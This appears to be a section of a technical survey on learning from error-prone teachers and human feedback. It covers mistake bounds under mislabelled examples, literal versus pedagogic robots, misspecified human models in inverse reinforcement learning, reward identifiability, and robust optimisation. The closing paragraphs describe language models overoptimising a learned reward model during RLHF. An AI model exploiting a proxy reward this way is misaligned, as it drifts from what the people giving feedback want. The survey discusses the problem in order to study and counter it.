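Their construction uses *secret sharing*, a cryptographic technique that Adi Shamir published in 1979. In a simple version, the secret is the height where a straight line crosses the vertical axis. One point elsewhere on the line reveals nothing about the secret, because lines through that point can cross the axis at any height. Two points determine the line, and therefore the secret. A cubic curve works the same way but needs four points.

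In the class for d = 5, the secret encodes the correct label of every example. Any combination of labels is possible, so knowing some of them doesn't help the learner predict the rest. When the learner mistakes a horse for a zebra, the teacher gives a feature of the form "is one of these two examples", and the second example's number encodes one point on a cubic curve. Each cited example has its own curve, so the learner can't combine points from different citations, and only the curves of real zebras contain the true secret.

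The teacher can exploit this by calling a horse a zebra. If the learner later cites this false zebra, it collects points on a curve that encodes a meaningless secret. The learner can't distinguish these points from genuine ones until it has all four, and it makes four mistakes collecting them. With ten such exceptions, the learner can make 40 mistakes on false zebras and then four more on a real one, for a total of 44, which exceeds the proved bound of 43.

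The table gives the bounds for d = 5. The last column is for a different kind of problem, with a Littlestone dimension of 5, and omits constants.

| Exceptions or wrong labels | Restarting, at most | Hardest teacher class, at least | Learning from labels, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65 | 43 | 22 |
| 100 | 605 | 403 | 127 |
| 1,000 | 6,005 | 4,003 | 1,076 |

The lower bound rules out a general method whose average regret shrinks to zero. Suppose d is 5 and the teacher makes exceptions in 5 per cent of rounds. Some teacher in the class agrees with the other 95 per cent of the feedback, but the learner can be wrong in about 20 per cent of rounds, however long it trains, so its regret stays at about 15 per cent per round. The same argument works for any d of at least 3. With labels alone, a finite Littlestone dimension is enough for no-regret learning.

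The learner should still use the features. This class has infinite Littlestone dimension, so a learner given only labels could make unlimited mistakes even with a perfect teacher.

### Problems where errors cost less

Few real teachers would encode the target in a cubic curve. In the component model, where a single feature separates any two groups with different labels, feedback errors add far fewer mistakes. Sabato gives an algorithm for m groups and k exceptions that makes on the order of m² + mk mistakes. The mistake bound d for a perfect teacher is of order m², so each exception adds about √d mistakes instead of d.

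The algorithm is almost the same as the rule list for a perfect teacher, but it deletes any rule that reaches m conditions. A rule that no exception has affected never has that many, because it needs at most one condition for each of the other groups. Each exception can spoil at most one rule, either by starting it or by adding a bad condition. The learner therefore creates at most m + k rules and deletes at most k of them. Every mistake starts a rule or adds a condition, so each rule that survives accounts for at most m mistakes and each deleted one for at most m + 1.

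For four groups and ten exceptions, this count gives an upper bound of 66 mistakes. The bound is 142 if we instead restart a learner that would make at most 12 mistakes with a perfect teacher.

Treating each exception as a group of its own can make the m² bound much larger, because a single feature must then separate that group from every other group with a different label. Dasgupta and Sabato show that meeting this requirement can take about as many groups as there are features. With 10,000 features, one exception could raise the bound from 1 to about 100 million.

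Errors in the feedback can cause even fewer extra mistakes if every group has its own label. The learner can then tell from the correct label which rule should have applied, and repair that rule by removing a condition. Sabato's algorithm makes at most 2m(m − 1) + 6k mistakes on average, so each exception adds at most six to the bound, regardless of the number of groups. Sabato leaves open whether the number added per exception can also be constant when groups share labels.

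Random examples also help. If a fraction ε of rounds are exceptions, another of Sabato's algorithms has a mistake rate that approaches ε, while the earlier bound by Dasgupta and Sabato only approached a rate of order m²ε. With m = 4 groups and 1 per cent exceptions, these rates are 1 per cent and something like 16 per cent.

Errors can therefore do very different amounts of harm in two problems with the same d. If the features are useless, as when the teacher always gives the feature "is this very example", the bound is the same as for labels alone. Bar Oz and colleagues leave open which properties of a problem determine how much harm each error does.

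### True remarks that mislead

Whether an unhelpful remark counts as an exception depends on which teachers the learner considers possible. In the problem with infinite strings of zeros and ones, the learner expects the teacher to name the target coordinate. Suppose the target is coordinate 6 and the teacher names coordinate 9, where the two strings also differ. The remark is true, but the learner will adopt the wrong rule.

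Since d is 1 in that problem, restarting limits the learner to 2k + 1 mistakes if the teacher does this k times. If the teacher does so every time, there is no limit. Allowing for teachers who name any difference at all wouldn't help, because there is then no finite mistake bound even without exceptions.

Partial correction is more forgiving, since its guarantee already covers a teacher who always fixes the least informative error.

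### Mistaking an ordinary action for a lesson

In the paperclip game, a robot did better by recognising that the person was trying to teach it. But a robot that expects lessons may misinterpret someone who is just doing the task. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether this mistake is worse than the reverse, treating someone who is teaching as if they were just doing the task. They call a person *literal* if they try to do the task well, and *pedagogic* if they choose actions that will inform a robot. A robot is called literal or pedagogic according to which kind of person it assumes it is learning from.

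In their example, a robot may use the pavement and has to learn only whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person walks on it half the time, while a pedagogic person always does, to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both use the pavement. The robot starts with a 50 per cent probability that the grass is allowed, then sees the person use the pavement. A robot that assumes the person is literal lowers the probability to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5), or one third, while one that assumes the person is pedagogic lowers it to zero.

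We can score the robot by the squared difference between its probability that the grass is allowed and the truth, which is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better, and the table gives the average after one walk.

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| Pedagogic person | 0.056 | 0 |

A robot that ignored the person and stayed at 50 per cent would also score 0.250, so a pedagogic robot learns nothing useful, on average, from a literal person. A literal robot learning from a pedagogic person makes a milder mistake, which shrinks with more evidence. If the person uses the pavement five times, the robot's probability that the grass is allowed falls to 3 per cent. But a pedagogic robot that has wrongly reached zero can't recover, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero.

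Milli and Dragan proved that the same ranking holds in any game where the person and the robot share a payoff:

1. With a pedagogic person, the pedagogic robot does at least as well as the literal one, because its strategy is the best response to that person.
2. With a literal robot, the pedagogic person does at least as well as the literal one, because they adapt their actions to that robot.
3. With a literal person, the literal robot does at least as well as the pedagogic one, because its strategy is the best response to that person.

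The last two steps imply that a literal robot with a pedagogic person never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

Another test of the robots used data from 60 people who had moved through a grid with tiles in three colours, each colour either safe or dangerous. Some knew that someone else would learn from their route and that they would earn a bonus if the learner did well. The literal robot identified the dangerous colours more accurately even when people were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant.

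Part of the reason is that some people who try to teach don't do it the way the model predicts. The pedagogic model fit only 70 per cent of these people better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten points to 90 per cent. The pedagogic robot still did better than the literal robot in the simulation, so real people must also differ from the model in other ways.

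A model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted people's routes much better than a purely literal or purely pedagogic model, but the robot that used it guessed their goals no more accurately. This can happen because a model may predict most of a person's actions well and still be wrong about the few that distinguish one goal from another.

### How accurate must the model of a person be?

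*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a person's reward function, the value they place on each outcome, from how they behave. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* points out that ordinary behaviour is far more plentiful than deliberate comparisons, but argues that the method is probably not worth pursuing if slight errors in the model of the person can cause large errors in the inferred reward function.

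*Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong kind of behaviour did far more damage than the irrational behaviour itself. For example, a person who doesn't look far ahead may walk to a small nearby reward without noticing a larger one further away. A robot that assumes they considered both will conclude that the distant reward can't be much better.

In the worst case, even a tiny error in the model of human behavior can cause a large error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves this for actions on a continuous scale. Suppose a robot sees someone set a dial to 0.37. The person behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, except that if they have one particular reward function, they are a billion times more likely than the model says to choose a setting in a minute interval around 0.37.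 The interval is so narrow that the model's overall error is negligible, but the observed setting falls inside it, so the robot misses by far the strongest clue about the person's reward.

This requires the model to be wrong in exactly the places where the robot has data, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Hong and colleagues also proved a more encouraging result:

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D.

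θ* is the parameters of the true reward, θ̃ is the robot's estimate of them, and D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's behaviour and the model. The constant c measures how sharply the log probability of an action curves as the reward changes. If c is 0.5 and D is 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04, and halving D halves this bound.

The theorem assumes that an action never becomes less likely and then more likely again as its reward keeps changing in the same direction. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla when the chocolate improves. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that breaks this reasonable-sounding rule.

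The researchers also tested the idea on a game in which ten people tried to land a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made the robot's model of the players more accurate, its estimate of the reward steadily improved. This was a fairly easy case, because the robot had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad.

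Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply a stricter standard. They ask which wrong models of human choice still lead to a reward function that ranks every policy correctly. Many robots use a model like the one in reward-rational choice, where a constant β represents how reliably people choose the better option. Skalse and Abate proved that this model still meets the standard if β is wrong, but not if anything else in the model is. If a model assumes that people always act optimally, any error in it breaks the guarantee.

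The standard is easier to meet if the robot only needs to find the best policy, because the formula then works for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best action most often. Skalse and Abate study when the ranking is exactly right, while Hong and colleagues study how far off the estimate can be, so their results are compatible.

A robot can also be wrong about which options a person had. For example, it might assume that someone could have pushed its arm in other directions when they could only push it down. According to Skalse and Abate, *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that this kind of mistake can be catastrophic.

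It is difficult to solve this by learning the model of the person from data too, as Armstrong and Mindermann show in work cited by Skalse and Abate. If a program learns people's goals and habits from the same behaviour, and prefers simple explanations, it can reach useless solutions. For example, it could explain why someone walks on the pavement by concluding that they like the pavement and choose well, or that they hate it and always choose badly.

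### Questions that more feedback can't settle

Even with a perfect model of the person and unlimited data, some facts about the reward can't be learned from the person's feedback. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what several kinds of feedback leave undetermined.

People who sometimes make mistakes can reveal more about their preferences than people who never do. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C. If they never make a mistake, their comparisons reveal only this order, so a robot can't tell whether they would rather have B for certain or an equal chance of A or C. If they instead choose A over B 73 per cent of the time and B over C 95 per cent of the time, the formula with β = 1 places A about one point above B and C about three points below B. The gamble is then worth about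 one point less than B, so the robot should choose B.

A wrong β doesn't change the ranking here. If β is really 2, all the differences halve and B is still better. But the method relies on people's mistakes following this exact pattern, and on enough repeated comparisons to measure the percentages.

Some reward functions also lead to identical behavior, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. Suppose a delivery route ends at depot A or depot B with equal probability. One reward function gives 10 points for A and none for B, and another gives 5 points for either. Both make the route worth 5 points on average, so people with either reward would make the same choices. It doesn't matter which reward the robot learns as long as the odds stay the same.

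Now suppose the first route ends at A 90 per cent of the time, and a second route is always worth 6. The first route is worth 9 under one reward function and 5 under the other, so a robot that learned the wrong reward function will pick the wrong route.

Skalse and Abate proved that after a slight change in the odds of an action's outcomes, or in how much the robot discounts later rewards, a reward that fits every demonstration can be as wrong as their scale allows. Demonstrations from one environment therefore can't guarantee good behaviour in another, but this is a worst case, and a robot may still do well in practice. The result about odds also depends on letting the reward vary with the outcome of an action as well as with the action itself.

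Combining two kinds of feedback helps if each rules out rewards that the other doesn't. However, Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds leave similar uncertainty about the reward in a fixed environment, so it may be more useful to watch people in several environments. In the delivery example, a robot that saw people choose routes under both sets of odds could tell the two rewards apart. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* uses this idea, choosing both the environments and the feedback for how much they reveal about the reward.

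Sometimes the form of the feedback limits what a learner can get from it. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* reports that, for the most common robot failures, its one-sentence corrections can't represent what the person means, so giving more of them doesn't help. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment*, a 2025 working paper, studies a related problem in which the rewards in two possible worlds differ only where feedback is unreliable. If people give the same feedback in both worlds, no learner can tell which one it is in.

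### Detecting and withstanding a wrong model

A robot can sometimes detect that its model is wrong when none of the preferences the model can represent explain what a person did. Suppose the model includes only the height and tilt of a cup, and someone pushes the robot's arm sideways, away from a laptop. No preference about height or tilt would make that push likely. The robot can flag the push as unexplained instead of changing the weights on height and tilt.

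*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes several methods of this kind, and others that look for features the teaching didn't cover well. Its own method uses the diagnosis to choose which pairs of paths the person should compare. The method in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) asks people for explanations that address the problem.

These checks can't detect a wrong model that fits the data. When a literal person uses the pavement, a pedagogic robot observes what it would expect if the grass were forbidden. The false clues in the secret-sharing construction also look genuine until the learner has collected enough of them.

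Another approach is to use several kinds of feedback, so that a wrong model of one kind does less damage. *MAVRL* (2026) corrupted one kind at a time while keeping the total amount of feedback fixed, and found that combining kinds made up for the corruption in most cases. Metz and colleagues found no reliable advantage in combining uncorrupted kinds, so the main benefit of combining them may be protection against a bad kind.

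Developers can also look for a policy that does reasonably well even if the learned reward is wrong. This matters for language models because developers often train them to score highly on a reward model, which predicts people's ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind this method, explains that training changes the language model's answers, so a reward model that was accurate on the old answers may be wrong about the new ones. The survey lists finding objectives that still work despite such errors among the most important open problems in the field.

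*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a failure in which the predicted reward keeps rising during training, while the score from a more trustworthy reward model first improves and then falls. One response is *distributionally robust optimisation*, which ranks policies by their worst score under any reward model close to the learned one. A policy that scores 9 under the learned model but could score as little as 2 under a nearby one would rank below a policy that scores 7 and never less than 6. The method offers no guarantee if the true reward lies outside this set of nearby models, and widening the set may favour policies so cautious that they do very little.
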